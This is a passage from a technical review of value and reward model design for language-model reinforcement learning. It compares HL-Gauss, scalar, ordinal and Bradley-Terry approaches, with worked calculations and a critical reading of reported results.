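| PPO, two-hot critic | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| PPO, HL-Gauss critic | 18.74 | 48.06 |

PPO with the scalar critic made the model more reliable but left it solving fewer distinct problems than before training, while PPO with HL-Gauss improved both measures. Pass@256 is very sensitive to rare successes. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 0.4% per attempt, average accuracy on it barely changes, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 64%. The test sets are also small. AIME24, the 2024 edition of an annual competition, has 30 problems, so the 13-point gain in pass@256 amounts to four problems.

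HL-Gauss also improved average accuracy in three other settings. With the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on the same competitions rose from 15.33% to 17.18%. It rose from 37.45% to 39.15% on mathematics with a code interpreter, and from 44.91% to 47.13% on questions that require searching for information. HL-Gauss had the higher average accuracy on every test set in all four settings.

This consistency is the best evidence that the gain is real, because *Start Classifying* reports no repeated runs or error bars. The test sets within a setting share the same trained models, so the evidence consists of four pairs of training runs. If the two critics were equally good, HL-Gauss would win all four about one time in 16. All the models are Qwen models with 4 to 7 billion parameters.

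### Does the smoothing matter?

The one-hot and two-bin critics did no better than the scalar critic on average accuracy. *Start Classifying* concludes that neither a larger head nor classification alone explains the gain from HL-Gauss, and credits its "smoothed, metric-aware value support." This explanation has a problem in the mathematics runs, where every label is exactly 0 or 1.

On this support, one-hot targets for the two labels decode to 0.001 and 0.999, so rounding error cannot explain one-hot's low score. Two-hot differs only by moving about 8% of each target's probability to a neighbouring bin, yet its average accuracy was 2.7 points higher. HL-Gauss puts about half of each target's probability on the nearest bin and most of the rest on the two bins beside it. Its targets for 0 and 1 are more than 100 σ apart and share practically no bins.

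Write P₀ and P₁ for the total probability that the critic gives to the bins around 0 and around 1, and g for the outcome. The HL-Gauss loss then splits into two parts:

L = −log P_g − Σ_i q_i log(p_i / P_g).

The term −log P_g is the loss of a two-bin critic. The sum depends only on how the critic divides probability among neighbouring bins. The best division is the same small bell curve for every input, so the network can learn it once. After that, P₀ + P₁ is close to 1, and the gradient at the last hidden state becomes

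gradient = (P₁ − g)(w̄₁ − w̄₀),

where w̄₀ and w̄₁ are averages of the weight rows for the bins around 0 and 1. For a given set of weights this is a single direction, as with a scalar head. No label falls between 0 and 1, so the order of the bins has nothing to teach the network. Any real difference between HL-Gauss and the two-bin critic must come from early training or from the effective size of the updates.

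The smoothing test raises the same doubt. Average accuracy fell from 18.74% to 17.00% to 16.48% as σ rose from 0.75 to 1 to 2 bin widths. *Start Classifying* suggests that wide smoothing blurs fine distinctions between values, but labels of 0 and 1 contain no fine distinctions. More than half of the drop from 18.74% to 17.00% comes from one competition, AIME25, where accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.9%. On the other four, HL-Gauss averaged 17.5% and two-hot 17.1%.

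Variation between training runs could produce differences like these. If so, that variation is about as large as the headline gain of 2.86 points, and the ranking of the categorical critics is unreliable until someone repeats the runs. The advantage over squared error is better supported because it recurred in other settings. The order of the bins could also matter where rewards take more than two values, as in the code-interpreter task, which gives a bonus for using the tool.

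### Calibration and the balance of advantages

To measure calibration, *Start Classifying* cut each response to AIME24 problems at four points and estimated the true success rate at each cut from 256 continuations. Over these 7,680 partial solutions, HL-Gauss had a 19.4% lower Brier score than the scalar critic and an 18.4% lower calibration error. The improvement was greatest where the true success rate was above 0 but below one half, with a Brier score of 0.121 for HL-Gauss and 0.296 for the scalar critic. The scalar critic's predictions were too high for partial solutions that were likely to fail and too low for those that were likely to succeed.

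*Start Classifying* does not specify which policy wrote the partial solutions and continuations. This matters because each critic learns the success rate of its own policy, so it may look miscalibrated on continuations by another policy.

*Start Classifying* connects calibration to the policy update through the average advantages of failed and successful responses. On AIME24 at the end of training, these averages were −0.597 and +0.227 for the scalar critic, a ratio of 2.63 in magnitude. For HL-Gauss, they were −0.466 and +0.458, a ratio of 1.02. The paper takes a ratio near 1 to indicate a balanced learning signal.

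At a success rate of p, a perfectly calibrated critic assigns an advantage of 1 − p to a success and −p to a failure. These are equal in size only when p = 0.5.

The same applies to a sample of many problems. Let P be the share of successes, and A₁ and A₀ the average advantages of successes and failures. Under a calibrated critic, advantages average zero over the whole sample, so

P·A₁ + (1 − P)·A₀ = 0, and therefore |A₀| / A₁ = P / (1 − P).

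The correct ratio equals the odds of success. The table converts each ratio reported for AIME24 into the success rate at which it would be correct.

| Training step | Scalar ratio | Correct if successes are | HL-Gauss ratio | Correct if successes are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.134 | 12% | 0.337 | 25% |
| 90 | 0.790 | 44% | 0.684 | 41% |
| 150 | 1.724 | 63% | 0.854 | 46% |
| 300 | 2.630 | 72% | 1.020 | 50% |

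Both ratios should rise during training as the policy improves, but both final policies solved AIME24 problems only about 35% of the time. The sample omits problems on which every response succeeded or every response failed, so its share of successes may differ somewhat, but 72% is implausible. The scalar critic almost certainly overestimated its policy. The HL-Gauss critic was much closer, but *Start Classifying* does not report the success rate needed to check its ratio of 1.02.

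The imbalance may not reach the policy, because many versions of PPO subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean makes the average advantage zero for any critic, so only errors that vary from one partial solution to another remain. By the formula above, the ratio then equals the odds of success in the batch. This contradicts the statement in *Start Classifying* that the normalization leaves the imbalance in place.

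The critics' mean scores can also be calculated from the averages, since the advantage is the outcome minus the score. At the end of training, the scalar critic gave successful responses an average score of 0.77 and failed ones 0.60. The HL-Gauss critic gave them 0.54 and 0.47. Its scores were more accurate in overall level but differed less between successes and failures. At the three earlier checkpoints, the two critics separated successes from failures about equally well.

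Less noise is a more plausible route from calibration to a better policy, because a wrong baseline makes the advantages larger. For a partial solution with success rate p, the mean squared advantage is

p(1 − p) + (V − p)².

At p = 0.1, a critic that outputs 0.4 doubles it from 0.09 to 0.18.

The effect of this noise depends on the batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with PPO, whose critics were trained on squared error, in more than 1,200 training runs. They approximate the expected cosine similarity between a batch's gradient and the true gradient as c / √(1 + ν/B), where B is the number of responses per update, ν measures the noise and c is the limit for very large batches. A critic can lower ν, but this helps little once B is much larger than ν. On mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses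 per update, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. If HL-Gauss works by reducing noise, its advantage over squared error should also shrink as batches grow. *Start Classifying* used only one batch size per task, so its results don't test this prediction.

### Keeping the scalar head but bounding it

An ordinary scalar head can predict a success rate of 1.3 or −0.2, whereas a categorical head cannot leave its support. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, removed this difference without using bins. For rewards between 0 and 1, they pass the scalar head's output z through a bounded function,

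V = ½ + arctan(z)/π,

and still train with squared error.

In the first experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so failure to reach nearly full reward would point to a fault in the training method. The advantage included later value estimates, which makes the policy more sensitive to the critic's errors. Training was unstable when the critic had an unbounded head and predicted out-of-range values, but the reward approached 1 once the head was bounded. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

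The full method, which also leaves the advantages unnormalized, improved on a strong scalar baseline across models of several sizes. The largest had 30 billion parameters, several times as many as any model in *Start Classifying*. The method also matched or beat one without a critic while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16. Scalar regression can therefore work well at this scale.

Neither study compares a bounded scalar critic with HL-Gauss, so part of the gain in *Start Classifying* could come from the bound. The two-bin critic is some evidence against this, because its output is also bounded and its average accuracy was no higher than the unbounded scalar critic's.

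### Critics that model the full return

*DisPPO* (2026), led by Zhijian Zhou, who was also lead author of *Start Classifying*, models the full distribution of returns by quantile regression instead of only the mean. It improved on existing training methods in mathematics, database queries, multi-step tool use and training on human preferences, with little overhead. *Beyond Scalar Critics* combines categorical and quantile distributions in one critic, on the grounds that a single number does not capture the tails of the return distribution.

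On tasks where the only reward is for a right or wrong answer, the success rate determines the whole return distribution, so a perfect model of that distribution provides no more information than a perfect scalar critic. Any gain from modeling the distribution on these tasks would have to come from easier training, as with HL-Gauss. Preference-based rewards take many values, so a full distribution can provide more information beyond the mean.

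Even then, the policy update has to use more than the mean. *DFPO* (2026) computes advantages directly on quantiles, by sorting the predicted returns for two successive states and subtracting them in order. Suppose the current state has the quantiles 0, 0, 1, 1 and the next state 0, 1, 1, 1, with no immediate reward and no discounting. The differences are 0, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, the same as the difference between the two states' means, 0.75 and 0.5. Since the calculation only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, the mean of the result always equals the ordinary advantage computed from the mean values, so a policy update that averages the differences would gain nothing from the rest of the distribution.

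The KL-penalized objective used in RLHF gives a clearer reason to learn the distribution. *Q♯* learns the optimal value function for that objective by distributional reinforcement learning and uses it to guide the reference policy. When the reward comes only at the end, the optimal value of a partial response is

β · log E[exp(R/β)],

where R is the final reward when the reference policy writes the rest. This depends on the whole distribution of R, and rare high rewards can dominate it. With rewards of 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and a success rate of 1%, the average reward is 0.01 but the optimal value is 0.54. A critic trained only to predict the average would lose this information if rewards took many values. With two values, the success rate is again enough.

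### Value models for search

Developers also use value models after training, to choose among partial solutions while a language model works on a problem. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million solutions. The value model predicts whether a partial solution will end up wrong, correct or unfinished at the length limit, and the probability of "correct" is its score. These classes are kinds of outcome, so the model needs no score bins or smoothing. The language model writes several continuations of up to 4,096 tokens, and the search keeps those with the highest scores. A vote weighted by score then picks the final answer.

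With 256 responses per problem, this method reached 45.7% on four sets of competition problems. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data reached 42.3% in the same search, and a plain majority vote reached 39.7%. Wang and colleagues' main experiments include no value model trained with squared error, so they are stronger evidence for learning from outcomes than for the classification loss. *KARL* (2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter model, trained by cross-entropy on success or failure, to guide a search agent in the same way.

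### When theory predicts a benefit

Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a condition under which cross-entropy should beat squared error. In their basic setting, a learner estimates the reward of each action from n examples and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and v* is the best achievable average. They analyse the log-loss, the cross-entropy of a two-bin critic:

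loss = −y log V − (1 − y) log(1 − V).

With this loss, the learner falls short of v* by at most order √((1 − v*)C/n) + C/n, where C grows with the number of actions and of candidate functions. If v* is close to 1, the first term nearly disappears and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With squared error, the estimation error can still shrink as slowly as 1/√n when v* is close to 1.

The proof uses an example that can be illustrated with n = 100. A common input, which makes up 99% of cases, always has the label 0.995. A rare input has a label of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between the true function, which predicts 0.995 and 0.5, and a wrong one, which predicts 0.962 and 0. Suppose the rare input appears once, with the label 0. The true function has a total squared error of 0.25, all from that one example. The wrong function's small errors on the 99 common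 examples add up to only 0.11, so a learner minimizing squared error selects the wrong function. Under log-loss, the wrong function's loss is 0.69 lower on the rare example but 2.35 higher on the common ones, so the learner selects the true function. The result changes because log-loss penalizes small errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily than squared error does.

This theory gives only limited support to HL-Gauss critics. The guarantee for a loss with K categories is weaker by a factor that grows with K, so it offers no reason to prefer 101 bins to two. The guarantee applies mainly when near-perfect reward is achievable, and it is far from achievable on hard competition problems. It also concerns policies that choose actions by their estimated value, whereas PPO uses the critic only to compute advantages.

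Ayoub and colleagues also tested the losses on balancing a simulated pendulum, a task that some policy can perform perfectly. The value functions were linear in a fixed set of features. With coarse features, training with log-loss or a categorical loss failed less often than training with squared error. With richer features, all three losses did about equally well, although learning was fastest with log-loss. The categorical loss was harder to tune because its results depended on the number and spacing of the bins.

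## Learning a distribution over ratings from comparisons

Preference data contain no numerical targets, but a categorical head can still learn from them if the loss is computed on pairs of responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) learned distributions of scores from comparisons in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* later introduced the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which does the same using a language model's own number tokens.

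### From two distributions to a win probability

OPRM adds no new head to the language model. Its prompt contains scoring criteria, the conversation and the response, explains that 1 to 3 means bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good, and ends with "Score:". The model's output layer then gives a probability for every possible next token. OPRM keeps the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 and rescales them to add up to one. The scale stops at 9 because common tokenizers split larger numbers into several tokens, so one pass through the network would no longer give the whole distribution.

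Write p_c(i) for the probability that the chosen response has rating i, and p_r(j) for the probability that the rejected response has rating j. If the two ratings are independent draws, the chosen response has the higher rating with probability

P = Σ_i p_c(i) · Σ_{j<i} p_r(j),

and the loss is −log P. Here is an example with three ratings:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
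| Rejected | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The chosen response scores higher when it gets a 2 and the rejected response gets a 1, or when it gets a 3 and the rejected response gets a 1 or a 2. This has probability P = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, so the loss is 0.60. The rejected response scores higher with probability 0.16, and the two tie with probability 0.29.

This loss gives no credit for ties. If the model gives two responses the same distribution p, then P = (1 − Σ_i p_i²)/2, whichever response the annotator chose. P is zero if p puts all its probability on one rating, which makes the loss infinite, and it is largest, at 4/9, if all nine ratings are equally likely. The loss therefore favours a flat distribution when the model gives both responses the same one, even if both are plainly mediocre. Counting a tie as half a win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their model of annotators,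 would remove this pressure, because P would then be one half for any shared distribution.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

A Bradley-Terry model also implies a distribution of scores for each response, but one with a fixed shape. Suppose the score is S = r + ε, where r is the output of the scalar head and ε is random noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). For two responses, let a = exp(r₁) and b = exp(r₂), and substitute u = exp(−s) for the score s. The density of the first score becomes a·exp(−au), and the probability that the second score is lower becomes exp(−bu). Hence

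P(S₁ > S₂) = ∫₀^∞ a·exp(−au)·exp(−bu) du = a/(a + b) = exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28 for every response, and only its location varies. OPRM lets the shape vary too, although nine ratings can only approximate a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper or lower limit.

The extra freedom allows predictions that are impossible with scalar scores. Suppose response A is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, response B to be rated 1, 6 or 8, and response C to be rated 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Annotators can have such circular preferences, for instance when they weigh several qualities against each other. But all three mean ratings are 5, so the usual decoding scores the responses as tied and loses the circular preference.

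### Why ratings move to the ends

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the direction of training by shifting a small probability ε up one rating. Moving ε of the chosen response's probability from rating k to k + 1 raises P by ε·p_r(k), because the response now also beats a rejected response with rating k. In the example, moving 0.1 from rating 1 to rating 2 raises P from 0.55 to 0.60. This gain is never negative, and neither is the gain from moving the rejected response's probability down.

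In practice the network adjusts the logits, the numbers that go into the softmax. A gradient step changes the chosen response's logit for rating k in proportion to

p_c(k) · (F(k) − P)/P,

where F(k) is the probability that the rejected response rates below k. Since P is the average of F(k) over the chosen response's own ratings, a rating gains only if it wins more often than that average. In the example, F is 0, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three ratings, and P is 0.55. The changes are −0.20, −0.03 and +0.23. Rating 2 loses even though it beats the rejected response half the time. For the rejected response the changes are the mirror image, and only rating 1 gains.

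The pressure toward extreme ratings disappears once the two responses' rating distributions no longer overlap. A chosen response that is certain to rate 2 beats one that is certain to rate 1, so a single comparison does not force either rating to 9. Inconsistent choices can push one response's predicted ratings toward both ends of the scale. Suppose its opponent always rates 2 on a three-point scale, and annotators choose the response 70% of the time. The best prediction puts 0.7 on rating 3 and 0.3 on rating 1, because a rating of 2 would tie, which counts as a win for neither response. If ties counted as half a win, 0.4 on rating 3 and 0.6 on rating 2 would fit equally well. Two peaks in OPRM's output can therefore come from the treatment of ties, and need not mean that annotators fall into two groups.

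### Why comparisons leave the spread open

Even without ties, many distributions fit the same comparisons. Suppose the rejected response is certain to rate 5. The chosen response might rate 6 with probability 0.75 and 4 with probability 0.25, or it might rate 9 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25. Both versions give P = 0.75, but the first has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, while the second has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 3.46. A comparison depends only on which rating is higher, so stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't change P.

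Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove the corresponding result for reward models that output a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The win probability is then

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

and besides the free constant familiar from Bradley-Terry, it has a free factor: multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number changes nothing. Bradley-Terry avoids this second problem by fixing the size of the noise in advance. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the factor can even differ between prompts, so a larger s on one prompt than on another tells us nothing by itself.

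An annotator who is generous to one response may be generous to the other, so the two scores may be correlated. Allowing for this makes their distribution even harder to recover. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many combinations of means and covariances then give the same pairwise probabilities. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would help in part, because they fix the prompts' free constants relative to one another, but they would still leave one constant and one factor free for the whole data set. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons also produced better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

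What OPRM learned about the digits in pretraining, the descriptions in the prompt, the rule for ties and the length of training must all influence the spread of its distribution over ratings. None of these is evidence about how uncertain the quality of a response is.

### Anchoring the scale with quality labels

Labels for single responses can distinguish between rating distributions that comparisons alone cannot. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses three labels, good, normal and bad, and assigns each a third of the scale. For a labelled pair, the sum in P then includes only ratings from the two labelled regions. In the example above, if the chosen response is labelled good and the rejected one normal, the wide version keeps P = 0.75 and the narrow version drops to zero, because neither 4 nor 6 counts as good. If both are labelled normal, the narrow version keeps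 P = 0.75 and the wide version drops to zero.

Under this restriction, when the two labels differ, the chosen response rates higher in every remaining combination of ratings, so P is the probability of one region times the probability of the other. As a side effect, moving a good response's rating from 7 to 9 no longer increases P. Region flooding fixes this by expanding the square of permitted combinations into a triangle, which adds others in which the chosen response still rates higher. This restores the pressure towards the ends of the scale. Unlabelled pairs can keep the original loss, so developers can label only part of their data.

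Fang and colleagues show why three labels are enough for a normal distribution. They correspond to two thresholds on the scale, τ₁ and τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response exceeds them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the matching points of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and the mean r = 1. If the response exceeded the lower threshold 97.7% of the time instead, r would still be 1 but s would be 1. A single threshold would give only one equation for these two unknowns. The same labels don't fully determine OPRM's distribution, which has eight free parameters. They determine how much probability lies in each third of the scale, but not how that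 probability divides among the three ratings in that third.

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, learning a variance without anchors improved accuracy only slightly. They tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of about 3,000 pairs in which the model has to score the better response higher. A 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on one preference data set reached 71.7%, the normal-distribution model without anchors reached 73.2%, and versions with anchors reached 78.4% to 82.1%. Without anchors, the predicted means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated, and anchors weakened the correlation.

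The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret than the proof. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, and the baselines did not receive them, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from stronger models. The gain also depended on the test. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the same Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than at least two anchored versions, which scored 58.2% and 56.3%.

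### How well OPRM works

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but those models differ in size, base model and training data. The gain was smaller in the controlled comparison, where replacing the OPRM loss with a Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four benchmarks. The paper does not specify whether the Bradley-Terry version also had a scalar head, so the gain may come from the loss alone or from the loss and the output layer together.

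An experiment on role-playing dialogues allows a comparison of models trained with and without quality labels. Six experts labelled the responses, and the test set had 500 questions with five to ten responses each. One of the Bradley-Terry models also used the labels, giving pairs with a larger gap in quality up to ten times the weight. The scores are averages of four accuracy measures for a 7-billion-parameter model.

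| Training method | Role-play data only | With general preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by quality gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

OPRM leads by 0.8 and 1.8 points without labels, and by 1.2 and 2.3 points with them. The advantage is consistent but modest, and using the labels matters about as much as choosing OPRM.

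On general data, the labels had mixed effects. They came mostly from GPT-4o, with corrections to mathematics and programming labels where the answer could be checked. They raised accuracy on PPE-Correctness, which tests such answers, by 1.1 to 2.1 points at every model size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, however, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper attributes this drop to noise in the automatic labels, which is consistent with the better results from expert labels on role-play. Dividing a scale from 0 to 9 unevenly changed the overall score by 0.1 points, so the exact boundaries mattered little.

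Adding comparisons also improved on training with labels alone. OPRM with labels reached an overall score of 73.9, against 70.6 for a plain three-class classifier decoded as the mean of 2, 5 and 8.

#### Calibration

To measure calibration, the paper added up OPRM's probabilities within each of three quality levels and compared them with reference labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. Expected calibration error was 26.7% for Qwen2.5-32B before any reward training, 10.6% with OPRM, and 5.2% with OPRM trained on quality labels as well. Training on comparisons therefore improved the calibration of a language model's ratings, and adding quality labels improved it further. The figures do not show that OPRM is better calibrated than a scalar Bradley-Terry model, which has no quality levels to test in this way. The drop from 10.6% to 5.2% is also partly due to the design, because GPT-4o was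 used for both the training labels and the reference labels.

The paper's worked cases show the practical benefit of an anchored scale. On a prompt to fill a gap in a sentence, both responses were correct, and the Bradley-Terry model scored the rejected one −1.12. It scored a wrong answer to a question about exponents higher, at −0.39. OPRM with quality labels scored that correct response 8.14 and the wrong one 2.05. Three hand-picked cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the problem follows directly from the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model.

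#### Decoding and cost

All these accuracies use the mean rating. Decoding by the most likely rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced so many ties. Suppose one response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for ratings 7, 8 and 9, and another has 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but their means are 8.3 and 7.7. Such ties lower accuracy on benchmarks that require a winner for every pair, although they can be useful elsewhere. This is a reason not to judge "discrete" reward models as a group, since the same trained network can keep or lose most of its advantage depending on how its ratings are decoded.

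OPRM takes no longer to train or run than a scalar model. On the same hardware, training took 6.9 hours, compared with 7.3 for Bradley-Terry. Scoring a test set took 2.1 minutes, compared with 5.5, because OPRM's ordinary output layer works with fast, widely used inference software.

### Discretizing the label and keeping a scalar score

Many preference data sets also record how strongly an annotator preferred a response, such as "slightly better" or "much better". A plain Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use this information. Some developers subtract a margin m from the score difference, so that the loss becomes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies the whole Bradley-Terry loss by m, a method called scaled Bradley-Terry. Both methods require choosing the values of m by hand.

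Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between the levels from data, using a standard statistical model called ordered logit. Let d be the difference between the scores of responses A and B, and let t₁ < t₂ < … be thresholds. The probability that the annotator's judgement falls at or below the k-th level is

σ(t_k − d).

With five levels, from "A much worse" to "A much better", and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities for d = 1 are 0.05, 0.14, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.27. For d = 3, the probability of "A much better" rises to 0.73. With only two levels and a threshold at zero, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

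This method discretizes the label. Each response still gets a single score from a scalar head, and the distribution over levels describes the comparison between two responses rather than the quality of either. The method also doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training example between the right thresholds, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds.

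The experiments covered 12 combinations of three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two data sets and two benchmarks. The main version, whose thresholds are symmetric around zero, had the highest average in 7 of them. Its mean score was 1.8 points above the best older method on RewardBench and 1.0 point above on RM-Bench. In individual combinations it ranged from about 4 points ahead to about 4 points behind, so the choice of base model can easily matter more than the choice of loss.

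On RewardBench, ordered logit made 282 errors, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the scores was 0.50 instead of 3.83. Under the logistic function, a gap of 3.83 corresponds to 98% confidence in the wrong response, so the smaller gap would be valuable for training a policy. But a model also makes smaller errors if all its scores lie closer together, which the penalty on thresholds encourages, so the drop in the number of errors is safer evidence of improvement.

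Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether fitting thresholds to a scalar model after training gives the same benefit, using three Bradley-Terry variants. On 448 test examples, the jointly trained model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best figures for thresholds fitted afterwards were 16.1% and 48.7%. However, always guessing the most common of the seven levels would be right at least 14.3% of the time, and two of the three fitted models did worse than that. This weakens the comparison, because it suggests poorly fitted thresholds as much as missing information in the scores.

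### Ratings or comparisons

The most direct way to score responses is to ask annotators to rate them. A model can then learn the ratings by squared error, like an ordinary scalar value model, or by classification over the rating levels, as in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Ratings and comparisons do not lead to the same scores, even with unlimited examples. Suppose 60% of annotators rate response A at 4 and B at 3, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 4. A wins 60% of comparisons, so Bradley-Terry scores it higher. But A's average rating is 2.4 and B's is 3.4, so regression scores B higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of winning, while squared error recovers the average rating.

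*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry score as log(p₊/p₋) when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of seeing the response as a chosen and as a rejected one. A high score therefore reflects how often a response wins in a particular data set, against whatever responses it was compared with there.

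To compare the two approaches fairly, Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and other qualities, then chose between the two responses in each pair and indicated how strong their preference was. The researchers removed pairs with unclear preferences, which left about 6,800 for training. All the reward models started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

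| Training method | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but most of this lead disappeared once the Bradley-Terry loss took the strength of preference into account. Training on both ratings and comparisons worked best, because comparisons record differences too fine for a five-point scale, while ratings record whether a response is any good at all. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The regression scores mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where each level has a meaning. The scores of the best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and could be interpreted only relative to other scores for the same prompt.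 A developer who wants to discard all poor responses from a data set can therefore set a threshold on the regression scores but not on the Bradley-Terry scores.

The gap is much wider for smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 base models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same collection of ratings and preferences. Regression scored higher on 37 of them, often by more than 10 points.

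| Base model | Regression (%) | Bradley-Terry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |

They conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model than Bradley-Terry training does, and report that Bradley-Terry training was unstable and overfitted more. But many of their Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%, which looks more like failed training than a limit of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry models were trained for one pass through the data and the regression models for two. Regression also received five ratings per response instead of one choice per pair, and the weights for combining the five came from a search on held-out comparisons, so the regression method did not use ratings alone.

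The ordered-logit experiments support the same conclusion. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same preference data, the margin version of Bradley-Terry reached 80.2% on RewardBench after eight passes with the strength labels. That is 11.5 points above the plain Bradley-Terry result of Ahrabian and colleagues and 3 points below their regression result. Most of the gap between their two results therefore seems to come from how the model is trained on comparisons and how much of the annotators' judgement the loss uses. Ratings are still the safer choice for small data sets, since they gave good results with less tuning.

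## Calibration and what the spread of the output measures

Half of the annotators might rate a response 1 and the other half 5, or all of them might rate it 3. Scalar regression outputs 3 in both cases, while a categorical head can output a different distribution for each. This extra information is useful only if the predicted distribution matches the actual ratings, and a well-calibrated average does not guarantee that.

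Calibration can mean three things for these models. Preference calibration concerns score differences: annotators should choose the favoured response in 70% of the pairs where the model gives it a probability of 70%. Mean calibration concerns the decoded score: responses with a score of 3 should have an average rating of 3, and 30% of the partial solutions that a critic scores at 0.3 should succeed. Distribution calibration concerns the whole predicted distribution p. For an outcome Y, it requires

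P(Y = i | p) = p_i for every bin or rating i,

so the ratings of all responses with the same predicted distribution must, taken together, follow that distribution. The type of head and the training data determine which of these a developer can test.

| Model | Preferences | Mean | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, Bradley-Terry loss | Yes | No | No |
| Scalar head, squared error | Only with a fitted conversion to probabilities | Yes | Only for right-or-wrong outcomes |
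| Categorical head, trained on ratings or returns | Only with an assumption about how two ratings vary together | Yes | Yes |
| Categorical head, trained on comparisons | Yes | Only with an anchored scale | Only with an anchored scale |

Calibrated distributions always have calibrated means, but they don't guarantee calibrated preferences. Suppose half the annotators rate response A at 5 and B at 4, and the other, stricter half rate A at 2 and B at 1. Even a model that predicts both distributions perfectly will give A only a 75% chance of beating B if it treats the two ratings as independent, although every annotator prefers A.

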